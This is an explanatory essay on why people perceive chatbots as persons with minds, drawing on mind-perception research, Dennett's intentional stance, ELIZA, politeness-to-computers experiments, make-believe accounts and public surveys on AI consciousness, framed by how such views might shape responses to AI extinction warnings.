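# Why people see chatbots as persons who can do anything, and how that affects their response to extinction warnings

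## What does it mean to see a chatbot as a person?

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a computer program in everyday language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Chatbots answer questions, draft letters, write software and keep up long conversations, and they refer to themselves as "I". Many people respond to them partly as they would to another person. Some also assume that something that talks this well can do most other things well too, as they would assume of an articulate person or a computer in a film. Some of the people who build these systems have publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. How people take that warning could depend on what they think AI is, and for many the AI they know best is a chatbot.

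### From language model to assistant to agent

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A three-hundred-word reply takes several hundred of these rounds.

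The probabilities come from training. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The training software feeds it a stretch of real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the numbers so that the model would have given that token a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code. Predicting the next line of a proof, or the culprit's name on the last page of a detective story, takes more than knowing which words tend to go together, and researchers disagree about how much understanding training produces.

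At this stage the model has no settled character. It can continue a recipe, or write both sides of an argument. If the text is a question, the model may continue it with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Developers therefore train the model further. They collect conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully, and train the model to produce the assistant's lines. Then people or other models compare alternative replies, and developers adjust the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. Many developers also reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. This training produces the assistant persona, a consistent character with a name, a manner and an "I". The company usually places instructions that the user does not see at the top of each conversation. The model then receives the whole exchange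 as one document, with markers that show whose turn it is, and continues the document at the assistant's turn. Replies contain "I" because developers trained the model to use it. Different examples would have trained the same network to talk like a pirate or never use the first person. It remains an open question whether anything inside the network corresponds to the "I", but the word alone is poor evidence that something does.

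A chatbot that only answers produces text and then stops until the user writes again. An AI agent is a language model with tools, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The developer connects the model to software that carries out some of its output as commands, such as searching the web, running a program or sending a message. The results are added to the model's text, the model produces the next command, and this repeats until the task is done or a limit stops it. The same model can serve in both roles, and many products switch between them, so a user may not notice the change. An agent's mistake can do direct damage, such as deleting a file, whereas somebody can ignore a false sentence from a chatbot.

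### Anthropomorphism and mind perception

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions, feelings or understanding, to something that is not human. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay et al., 2026) covers 22 studies and found that most define it in roughly this way, though they measure it very differently. The review distinguishes this attribution from the cues that encourage it, which include first-person pronouns, phrases like "I understand" or "I feel", names, voices, avatars and emojis. The distinction is useful because a company controls the cues but not fully how users interpret them. People can also anthropomorphise something that offers hardly any cues.

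Mind perception is the narrower judgement that something has a mind. Psychologists usually measure it along two dimensions from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In the study, website visitors compared thirteen characters: seven living humans, from a fetus to the respondent, and a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each mental-capacity survey covered one capacity, such as feeling pain, and asked which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of it. Other surveys asked for personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers used the 2,399 completed surveys to work out which capacities rose and fell together across the characters.

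Ratings of characters on eighteen capacities fell into two groups. The first, experience, covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings. The second, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for another 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience, which a single scale from "no mind" to "full mind" could not have shown. The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. How much people thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency.

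The respondents were volunteers, on average 30 years old, and most often female, white, Christian and Democrat. The analysis compares thirteen characters, so it mainly shows how people tell those characters apart. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that it is premature to conclude that people divide mental life itself into the same two parts. The two dimensions are still convenient terms for discussing chatbots, with two caveats. Agency here is something an observer perceives, whereas "AI agent" describes how engineers have set a system up. And neither dimension measures general competence, so someone might credit a chatbot with planning and thought and still doubt that it could book a train ticket.

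### Acting, predicting and believing

"She treats it like a person" can mean that she behaves towards the chatbot as she would towards a person, that she predicts what it will do by attributing beliefs and goals to it, or that she believes it has a mind. One of these can be true without the others more easily than everyday talk suggests.

The weakest sense of seeing a chatbot as a person is behaving towards it as if it were one. Ferrario and colleagues cite a long line of research on human-computer interaction which found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know that nobody is there. Typing "please" to a chatbot therefore shows manners or habit, but not what the person believes about machine minds.

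In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means using the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the material and assuming that the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated to predict from. It means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. For example, one might predict that a chess program won't take a knight because it knows it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett applies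 the method to people, clams and thermostats, and mentions an electrician who reasoned about what lightning "wants".

Most users have no workable design stance towards a chatbot, since knowing that it predicts tokens does not tell them what it will answer about their tax return. Ascribing beliefs to it does help them predict its answers. For example, a man asks a chatbot to plan a trip and gets an itinerary for the wrong month. He reckons that it "thinks" he is travelling in May, writes "sorry, I meant June", and gets the right itinerary. He has apologised to the program and predicted it successfully by ascribing a belief, but he may still consistently deny that it has a mind. Theriault and Young (2014) make the same point about older machines, noting that people can speak of a car as having a mind of its own while understanding that a real mind might need something like a brain.

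In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in volume is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. In an earlier passage, reproduced in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he claims more modestly that some computers are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious. Even if the stronger thesis is right, it shows only that a machine can have beliefs and desires, not that it can feel hunger, pain or joy. It also does not establish what the man at dinner thinks the machine has, which is a psychological question that we can answer only by asking him.

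Dennett's rule for the intentional stance is to start by assuming that a system is perfectly rational and revise downwards. The rule also credits the system with knowing every relevant truth its experience has exposed it to. This works well with people, but someone who applies it to a program that has "read" most of the internet will start with a very high estimate of what the program knows and can do. This is an inference from Dennett's account, not an experimental result, but it suggests how people could go from seeing a chatbot as a person to seeing it as a person who can do anything.

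### ELIZA

People reacted to a conversing program in these ways long before language models existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA in the 1960s. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping that a plain explanation would dispel its magic. ELIZA followed a script, a list of keywords with rules attached, and was not trained on any data. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly restates what the patient says as questions.

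The program scanned the typed sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. It tried that keyword's templates until one fitted, used that template to split the sentence into pieces, and put one piece into a stock reply. Weizenbaum's example is "It seems that you hate me". One template matches "you", then any words, then "me". This isolates "hate", and the program replies "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have handled any other verb the same way. It also turned "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words.

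Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* also describes how the program handled a sentence without a keyword. The program could print a filler such as "Please go on", or return to something the user had typed earlier, because it stored certain sentences containing "my". The largest keyword dictionary anyone had tried at the time held about fifty entries.

In the published sample conversation with ELIZA, a woman types that men are all alike, and the program prints "In what way". A little later she types that her boyfriend made her come, and it prints "Your boyfriend made you come here", which is her own sentence with the pronouns exchanged. Towards the end she types one word, "Bullies". The program retrieves her stored sentence about her boyfriend and prints a question about whether this has anything to do with him making her come, which reads like a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding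 by Computers* (1967) points out that every earlier reply is based only on the line just above it, so readers supply any continuity they feel in that part of the conversation. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares the archived and printed versions, which differ in wording and content, and concludes that the published text was tidied somewhat.

Much of ELIZA's apparent understanding came from its role as a therapist. If a patient mentions a boat ride and a psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum saw that users made the same assumption about ELIZA and supplied the knowledge and insight themselves. He had also told them to imagine a problem, pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role. When they left it, the replies quickly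 got worse.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program kept up its illusion. The incident is a good example of someone acting as if she were talking privately with a person while knowing she wasn't. But it is weaker than its fame suggests, because someone writing a diary might also want her boss to stop reading over her shoulder. Weizenbaum reported that some other users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

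Weizenbaum was disturbed partly by how little it had taken. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the Eliza Archaeology project quotes, he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He also had a more practical worry as early as 1966. People were starting to base important decisions on computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of judgement that deserves to be believed. Later reactions bore him out to some extent. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture slide on the book, lists among the reactions that shocked him therapists' suggestions to automate therapy and the belief that ELIZA had solved the understanding of natural language. Those people had inferred from a fluent conversation an ability that the program did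 not have. This evidence is all anecdotal, and nobody counted how many users reacted in which way.

### The question

Seeing AI as a person might make a warning of extinction easier to believe, since a person can have motives and carry out a plan, or harder to believe, because the chatbot has been polite and helpful. Writers sometimes assert a link between humanising AI and fearing it without testing it. Ji's *Demystify ChatGPT* argues from roughly 10,000 tweets that anthropomorphism produces overblown fears of AI. Human-like language appeared in 15% of the tweets from the time of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and in 25% of those after ChatGPT arrived. Of the ChatGPT tweets, 30% framed the technology as a threat. Ji sorted the tweets by matching words, and does not report whether the tweets that humanised ChatGPT were the ones that framed it as a threat. Even if they were,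 fear might have led people to humanise ChatGPT, rather than the reverse.

Extinction odds are a person's stated probability that AI will cause the death of all humans. When someone who builds AI gives substantial odds, does the intuition that a chatbot is a person who can do anything change how people respond to those odds, and if so, in which direction?

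## Why does conversation make people see a person?

How much the intuition that a chatbot is a person affects someone's estimate of extinction risk probably depends on why they have it. Someone who is polite to a chatbot out of habit may keep the same opinions about AI, but someone who sincerely believes it has wishes of its own will find it harder to keep that belief out of their judgement of what AI might do. Psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations of why people respond to chatbots as they do, some with much better evidence than others.

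### Knowledge, prediction and company

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed the best-known theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) summarises the theory's three factors: people attribute human qualities to something more readily when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they lack contact with other people.

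Suppose a woman asks a chatbot at midnight how to word a complaint to her landlord. It answers in polite, complete sentences and asks whether she has photographs of the leak. Almost everything else that has asked her such a question was a person, and she knows next to nothing about language models, so she draws on what she knows about people. She also wants to predict and control what the program does. Last night it gave her a firm letter and tonight a timid one, partly because the software picks tokens with some randomness. She wants the firm one back, so she has a reason to take Dennett's intentional stance and ask herself what the chatbot "thinks she is after". Finally, her friends are asleep, and she may want someone to talk to.

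In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz and colleagues tested whether people anthropomorphise things because they want to predict them. Participants anthropomorphised non-human agents more when the researchers made the agents seem less predictable or gave participants a stronger incentive to master them. In the last experiment, anthropomorphising a thing also made it seem easier to predict, which would explain why people keep doing it.

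Much of the evidence on chatbots is correlational. Fabes and colleagues cite findings that lonelier people anthropomorphise chatbots more, and that people with a general tendency to anthropomorphise feel more connected after talking to one. The first finding fits the theory, but it could also arise if people who treat a chatbot as company see less of their friends and so become lonelier.

The theory explains why people see a chatbot as a person better than it explains why they think that person can do anything. Loneliness gives the woman a reason to see the program as a friend, but not to think it can do her taxes. Only her reliance on what she knows about people would lead her to think that, because she knows what articulate people can usually do.

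### Politeness to computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. Their slogan was "computers are social actors". One of their experiments started from the fact that people judge an interviewer's performance more kindly when she asks about it herself than when a stranger asks.

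In an experiment reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), thirty people worked through a task with a text-based computer and then rated the computer's performance. Some gave their ratings on that same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it higher, as though criticism might offend it, and their ratings varied less. A second experiment, with thirty participants and computers that spoke, gave the same pattern.

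Related experiments, summarised by Fabes and colleagues, found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers with gendered cues and favoured a computer on their own "team", even while denying that computers deserved social treatment. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nass and Moon therefore reserved the word "anthropomorphism" for a deliberate belief that the machine has human characteristics.

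*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) directly repeated the politeness study and no longer found the effect. CASA stands for "computers are social actors". Heyselaar suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. If so, politeness to chatbots could fade as well. Another possibility is that the original estimate was unreliable, since the study had only thirty people spread over three groups. In either case, the 1990s experiments are weak evidence about chatbots. Fabes and colleagues point out that they typically involved single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules, while a chatbot may remember its user and change over months of use.

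### Fluent language as a cue

Unlike a car or an alarm clock, a chatbot can hold a conversation. In *There’s a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel*, Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Matharu that people have never before been able to talk to something that talks back as if it were like them. Parrots and telephone menus can repeat phrases, but until recently only humans could follow an argument and give a relevant answer.

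We can measure how strongly a good answer suggests that a mind wrote it by dividing the probability of getting such an answer from something with a mind by the probability of getting it from something without one. For most of history the second probability was close to zero, so the ratio was enormous and nobody needed to think about it. If mindless programs can produce equally good answers, the ratio falls towards one and fluency is almost no evidence of a mind. People who learned to talk when the ratio was high would probably go on reacting as if it still were. This last claim is an inference, but a natural one, because every other fluent stranger they have met was a person.

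This reaction may not be a mistake, because some philosophers doubt that a program could produce such answers with nothing mind-like inside. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments for denying that language models have minds. One is that their impressive behaviour breaks down when the task changes slightly, and the other is that their training explains the behaviour without any mental states. The paper treats both as serious challenges but finds that neither conclusively shows that language models have no mental states.

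Experiments on text chats come closer to isolating the effect of words. *Τα chatbots «δένονται» περισσότερο με τους ανθρώπους*, a report on the Greek news site Flash, describes experiments in which young adults got to know a stranger online through questions that moved from small talk to personal confessions. At first all the participants believed they were writing to a human, though half were writing to an AI character. The two groups felt equally close to their partners on light topics, but on emotional topics the people unknowingly writing to the AI felt closer. The AI had used more words about feelings and private thoughts, and people confided in return.

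The researchers then told some participants that their partner was a human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true. The AI label alone reduced closeness and shortened people's replies, but these participants still felt closer to their partner than they had at the start. So text is enough to create a bond, though a weaker one when people believe an AI wrote it. However, the participants were students who only exchanged text, and feeling close to a partner is not the same as attributing a mind to it.

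People form bonds with chatbots even though the language is not a perfect imitation of human writing. Researchers in Zurich and Amsterdam found that AI writing remains "systematically distinguishable from human communication", according to TechCentral.ie's *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*. People bonded even with ELIZA, whose imitation was far cruder. *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports a small study of chatbots that imitate dead relatives, which suggests that emotional fit does more to make them feel real than getting every fact right.

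### What product design adds

Companies can strengthen or weaken the impression of a person that a chatbot's language gives. The word "I" is the most obvious cue, but its effect is limited. Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had more than 2,000 Americans use a mock chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text, with or without a voice. The voice made people anthropomorphise the program more. The word "I" made its information seem more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested.

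A name usually comes with a description of who the assistant is supposed to be, and that description can matter a good deal. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Khadpe and others that changed only the metaphor used to introduce a chatbot, making it sound more or less competent. The chatbot behaved the same way each time, but people's ratings of it and their willingness to adopt it shifted substantially. The experiment does not show what effect a name would have without a description.

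A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions seems more like an acquaintance. Cox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people felt less judged by a chatbot that said it could not remember them between conversations. It is hard to feel judged by a chatbot without thinking, at least for the moment, that it has an opinion of you. Users also rated a mental health chatbot as more empathic when Schmidmaier and others added short "inner reflections" to it, such as "That makes me sad".

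Many chatbots now also display "thinking" before they answer. Cox and colleagues tested the effect of this with 234 people in the United States, who each described two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. One group saw a panel for five seconds in which the chatbot wrote that it aimed to be supportive and to validate the user's feelings. Another group saw a panel about reliable knowledge and expert guidance, and a third saw no panel. The chatbot then gave a short suggestion.

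| Average rating | Emotional "thinking" | Expert "thinking" | No "thinking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Wish to talk to it again (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

The emotional panel raised emotional responsiveness compared with both other groups, and warmth compared with no panel. The expert panel raised understanding and trust compared with no panel. The differences in competence and the wish to return were too small to rule out chance.

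The researchers generated the panel text and the suggestion separately, using the same instructions for the suggestion in all three groups, so the "thinking" did not shape the suggestion. One participant still felt that the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances", and others compared it to a friend. The group without a panel also had no five-second wait, so the pause itself may have caused some of the effect. It cannot have caused all of it, because the expert group had the same pause and rated the chatbot as less emotionally responsive than the emotional group did. Some participants disliked the display and called it "patronizing" or "weird".

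Cox and colleagues also asked participants at the end whether they believed that chatbots have feelings or intelligence, and the groups did not differ significantly. Two short exchanges are a weak test of such general beliefs, but the result suggests that a design feature can make one conversation feel warmer without changing what people think chatbots are. It is also slight evidence against the idea that every humanlike feature makes a system look more capable.

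Users differ, as do the cues designers choose, but researchers cannot assign people to be lonely or outgoing. In November 2026, Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating both sides of the conversation. One language model played the user, with a private goal and a two- or three-sentence description of one characteristic, such as anxiety about attachment or little knowledge of AI. Another played the assistant, with instructions to be neutral, to encourage the user's independence or to put the user's comfort first. In half of the set-ups, the assistant also had five facts about the user, as if from earlier sessions.

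The simulation produced 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. A classifier then labelled whether each user message treated the assistant as having a mind, as "What do you think?" and "I haven't told anyone this" both did. Nine of the thirteen characteristics made such messages more common than they were for a simulated user with no special description. Attachment anxiety raised their share by 13.4 percentage points, extraversion by 12.1, an unmet need for company by 10.2, openness by 8.5 and the wish to understand the system by 7.6. Low knowledge of AI raised it by less, and its effect reversed in one check.

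These results partly fit the three-factor theory, since the need for company and the wish to understand both had the predicted effect. Extraversion fits less well, because nothing in the theory implies that outgoing people should see more of a mind. The assistant's style barely changed the users' messages, but instructions to put the user's comfort first led the assistant to present itself more often as having a mind. Memory led users to attribute more of a mind to the assistant only with some of the models that played the user.

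But these users were simulated, and a language model told to crave closeness will write the way such people write in its training data, which may include stereotypes and psychologists' own theories. The prompts for attachment anxiety and unmet need for company both describe wanting closeness or a listener, which is similar to what the classifier counted. Swapping the model that played the user changed both the overall level and the size of the effects. When Yan and colleagues left out messages that only asked for the assistant's view, the effects of attachment anxiety and extraversion fell by about half. Earlier research found that real people with high attachment anxiety trust AI less. That doesn't contradict the simulation, because people can see a mind in something and still distrust it, but it shows how little we can conclude from the simulated result. Yan and colleagues offer their findings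 as hypotheses for studies with humans.

### The make-believe account

According to a rival account, people who treat a chatbot as a person are pretending, as readers do with a novel, and they know that nobody is there. A reader can cry over a character's death and then give the book to a charity shop without being inconsistent, because she never believed that anyone died.

In 2026, news reports presented *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds*, by the University of Exeter philosopher Tom Roberts, as a new study of why people feel no guilt about switching chatbots off. The paper is a philosophical argument, not a survey or an experiment. One of the reports, Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, prints the abstract, which doesn't mention measuring anyone's guilt.

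Roberts starts with the realist view, which takes a chatbot's command of language as evidence of underlying mental capacities. He objects that many mental states seem to depend on having a living body. Hunger, fear, sight and getting ready to grab something all involve organs, muscles and senses, and it is unclear how a digital system could have any of these states. Someone who rejects realism for this reason still has to explain why people confide in chatbots, thank them and miss them. Roberts answers that people imagine or make believe that they are talking to an autonomous agent with thoughts and experiences, as they do with traditional fictional characters.

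Chatbot fictions are unusual because the character answers back, the user helps write the story and appears in it, and there is no author in the ordinary sense. The fiction also mixes with reality, since a made-up friend can discuss this morning's news. Roberts warns that this is dangerous because a character can be both charming and unreliable, and may persuade people of falsehoods.

This account explains why people can grow attached to a chatbot and still wipe its memory. Their affection is real, as it is for characters in books, but they lack the belief that would give them an obligation to it. In the University of Exeter's press release, *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Roberts says that users know "that little is at stake, morally speaking". According to the release, people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory and do not worry that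 it gets bored between conversations.

Other versions address different questions. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) asks how people can learn facts from a program whose words, on several theories of meaning, mean nothing. He answers that the outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe, and that users learn about the world by playing the game, much as they would by reading an instrument. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) ask why people who know that a robot is a machine still treat it as a receptionist or a tutor. They propose that people view the robot as a depiction of such a person, roughly as an audience views a puppet.

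The make-believe account fits a lot of everyday behaviour, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headlines suggest. People who feel little guilt when they delete a chatbot might believe that it can think but cannot suffer (high agency, low experience), or assume that the same character will return in a new conversation. People also often feel little guilt about harming animals that they sincerely believe can feel pain, so a lack of guilt is poor evidence that they were only pretending the chatbot was a person.

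Fabes and colleagues cite research on people who form romantic attachments to AI companions and mourn them when they change or disappear. When the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic features, users compared the change to a partner's lobotomy. Such grief is some evidence against the idea that little is at stake, but it does not refute the make-believe account, since people also mourn when a television series kills off a favourite character. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of twelve studies, which concludes that bonds with robots and chatbots can be personally meaningful, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. That result fits make-believe and a mild social response without pretence equally well.

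Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagrees more directly. TechCentral.ie quotes her as saying that people who form a connection with a robot "start to think that it’s alive" and that it loves them. The report also mentions interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the phone. If she is right, some people who start out pretending may come to believe. We cannot tell from the interviews how common this is. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison with fiction is helpful, but argues that it does not resolve the ethical worries about dependency and delusion.

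### Telling make-believe from belief

People who believe that a chatbot has intentions will still believe it when they consider extinction warnings, whereas people who are only pretending can stop when the subject turns serious, and then have no particular reason to expect AI to want anything. This is an inference from the two accounts, and testing it would first require a way to tell which users believe and which are pretending.

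In *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) separate the philosophical claim that robots are depictions from the psychological claim that people take them to be depictions. Similarly, showing that a chatbot has no mind would not settle whether its users are pretending that it has one or mistakenly believe that it does.

The obvious method is to ask people, but Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, doubts that people can observe the relevant processes in themselves, so their reports may be incomplete or inaccurate. In a looser version of the account, people need not consciously pretend, only act as if somebody were there. This version is very hard to test because it predicts the same behaviour as the automatic politeness that Nass described, and critics of the depiction theory have argued that more general mental processes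 explain such behaviour just as well.

Better evidence would come from situations in which pretending and believing lead to different choices. Researchers could offer users money, in private, to permanently delete a companion chatbot, and compare the price they ask with what players ask for a beloved video game character. They could then give half of the users credible evidence that the chatbot can, or cannot, suffer. This should change believers' prices a lot but pretenders' prices hardly at all, because readers do not love a character less when reminded that she is made up.

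Promises could also be used to test whether users are only pretending that a chatbot is a person. Suppose a chatbot promises to remind a user about a deadline tomorrow but has no way to send the reminder. A user who is only pretending can enjoy the promise and still set an alarm. If a user skips the alarm because of the promise, they have relied on the chatbot as they would on a person, and have also assumed it can do something it can't.

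## What kind of mind do people see in a chatbot?

Most researchers who study what people believe about chatbots ask people directly. They can't tell from the answers whether a belief is sincere or make-believe, but they can learn which mental abilities people attribute to a chatbot when asked to think about it, and how strongly.

### "Some degree" of consciousness

In 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming gave 300 US residents a short description of ChatGPT and asked whether it has conscious experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be ChatGPT. People answered on a scale from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). When the results came out in 2024, Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that 67% had attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. The article opens by claiming that most people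 think these systems have conscious experiences "just like humans".

The 67% figure can't support that claim, because "none" here means choosing exactly 1. Someone who thinks ChatGPT almost certainly feels nothing might choose 3, and would then count towards the 67% along with anyone who is sure that it suffers. The scale also doesn't specify whether a 30 means a faint consciousness or a 30% chance of a full one.

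The typical rating is more informative. In the summer of 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming put the same question to 410 US adults for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). This time 57% chose a rating above 1. The median rating was 6 and the mean 21.5, which implies that this 57% averaged about 37. Many of them were therefore doing more than hedging, but on average they still leaned towards "no".

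The share who chose 1 was 43%, compared with 33% about a year earlier. This is poor evidence that belief in conscious chatbots was falling, because there are only two samples and the second study included an extra task. But it doesn't support the idea that such belief was spreading quickly.

In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher ratings. Colombatto had expected the reverse, because frequent users might come to see it as a tool, and told the student newspaper Imprint that it is unknown which causes which. Talking to ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, or people who already think it is conscious may want to talk to it more. Some evidence favours the first explanation. Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* describes a study in which reading real ChatGPT transcripts made people anthropomorphise the program more. The second explanation does not account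 for this result, because reading a few transcripts could not have changed who chose to use ChatGPT. Both explanations could still be partly right.

Surveys elsewhere also report large percentages based on a low threshold. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 people in Poland chose a rating above 1 on a 1–100 scale. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning ones slightly less.

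Asking for a probability removes some of the ambiguity. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving the world, and feeling things such as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. They then asked some respondents how likely AI systems were to have it at various dates.

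| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The public's median of 5% is close to the median of 6 out of 100 that Colombatto and colleagues found a few months later with a different question. Dreksler's means were higher, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority in each group gave large probabilities. So the typical American in 2024 thought that AI probably felt nothing yet but might well come to feel something within a lifetime. Someone with that view could easily dismiss the idea that today's chatbot is a person and still take seriously a warning about AI ten years from now.

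### Intelligence without much feeling

People are much more willing to credit a chatbot with intelligence than with feelings. Colombatto and colleagues asked their 410 participants to rate, again from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. The ratings fell into two groups that resemble agency and experience. The ten items about intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, averaged 59, and the ten about experience, such as fear, guilt and pleasure, averaged 12.

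These two kinds of judgement also related differently to how people behaved. The same participants answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw one attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as people's own first answers.

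Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, and those who rated it as more capable of feeling took it slightly less often. The correlation between consciousness ratings and taking advice was −0.10, which is too weak to establish a negative link, but the researchers found strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported trusting its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). The two results are compatible, since people can trust someone in general without relying on them for factual questions.

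The study used a low-stakes quiz and measured only correlations. It is still direct evidence that seeing feelings in a chatbot is different from relying on it for information, and that this reliance depends on how intelligent people think the chatbot is.

Some people do connect feeling with ability, however. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such task for which a majority of the AI researchers agreed. A man who thinks a therapist needs subjective experience, and then gets good advice about his divorce from a chatbot, has to conclude either that the chatbot feels something or that it wasn't really doing therapy.

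In the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. The question was about hypothetical systems, so the answers do not show that people who see feelings in ChatGPT are more afraid of it.

### What Americans compare AI to

Rating scales make people consider capacities, such as guilt, that they may never have associated with a chatbot. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand a month, but technical problems left four months without data. The sample matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, and produced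 11,790 usable metaphors.

The researchers sorted most of the answers into twenty groups. The largest were tools such as calculators (10%), brains (10%), search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%). Friends made up 2%. Few answers named a being that can literally do anything. Genies, wizards and fortune tellers made up 4%, and gods made up 1%.

Language models then scored each metaphor. For human-likeness, a model estimated whether "he" or "she" was more probable than "it" in place of "AI". The teacher metaphor counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, another model measured how close the metaphor's meaning was to lists of words that people associate with being warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

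Over the period, perceived human-likeness rose by 34% and perceived warmth by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants and gods became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. Individual metaphors that were more human-like tended to imply slightly more warmth (a correlation of 0.17) and very slightly less competence (−0.07).

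Perceived competence fell as perceived human-likeness rose, which counts against the idea that people always expect more ability from something they see as a person. A chatbot can seem human without seeming capable, since many people are not very competent. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time, talks a lot and doesn't understand the context.

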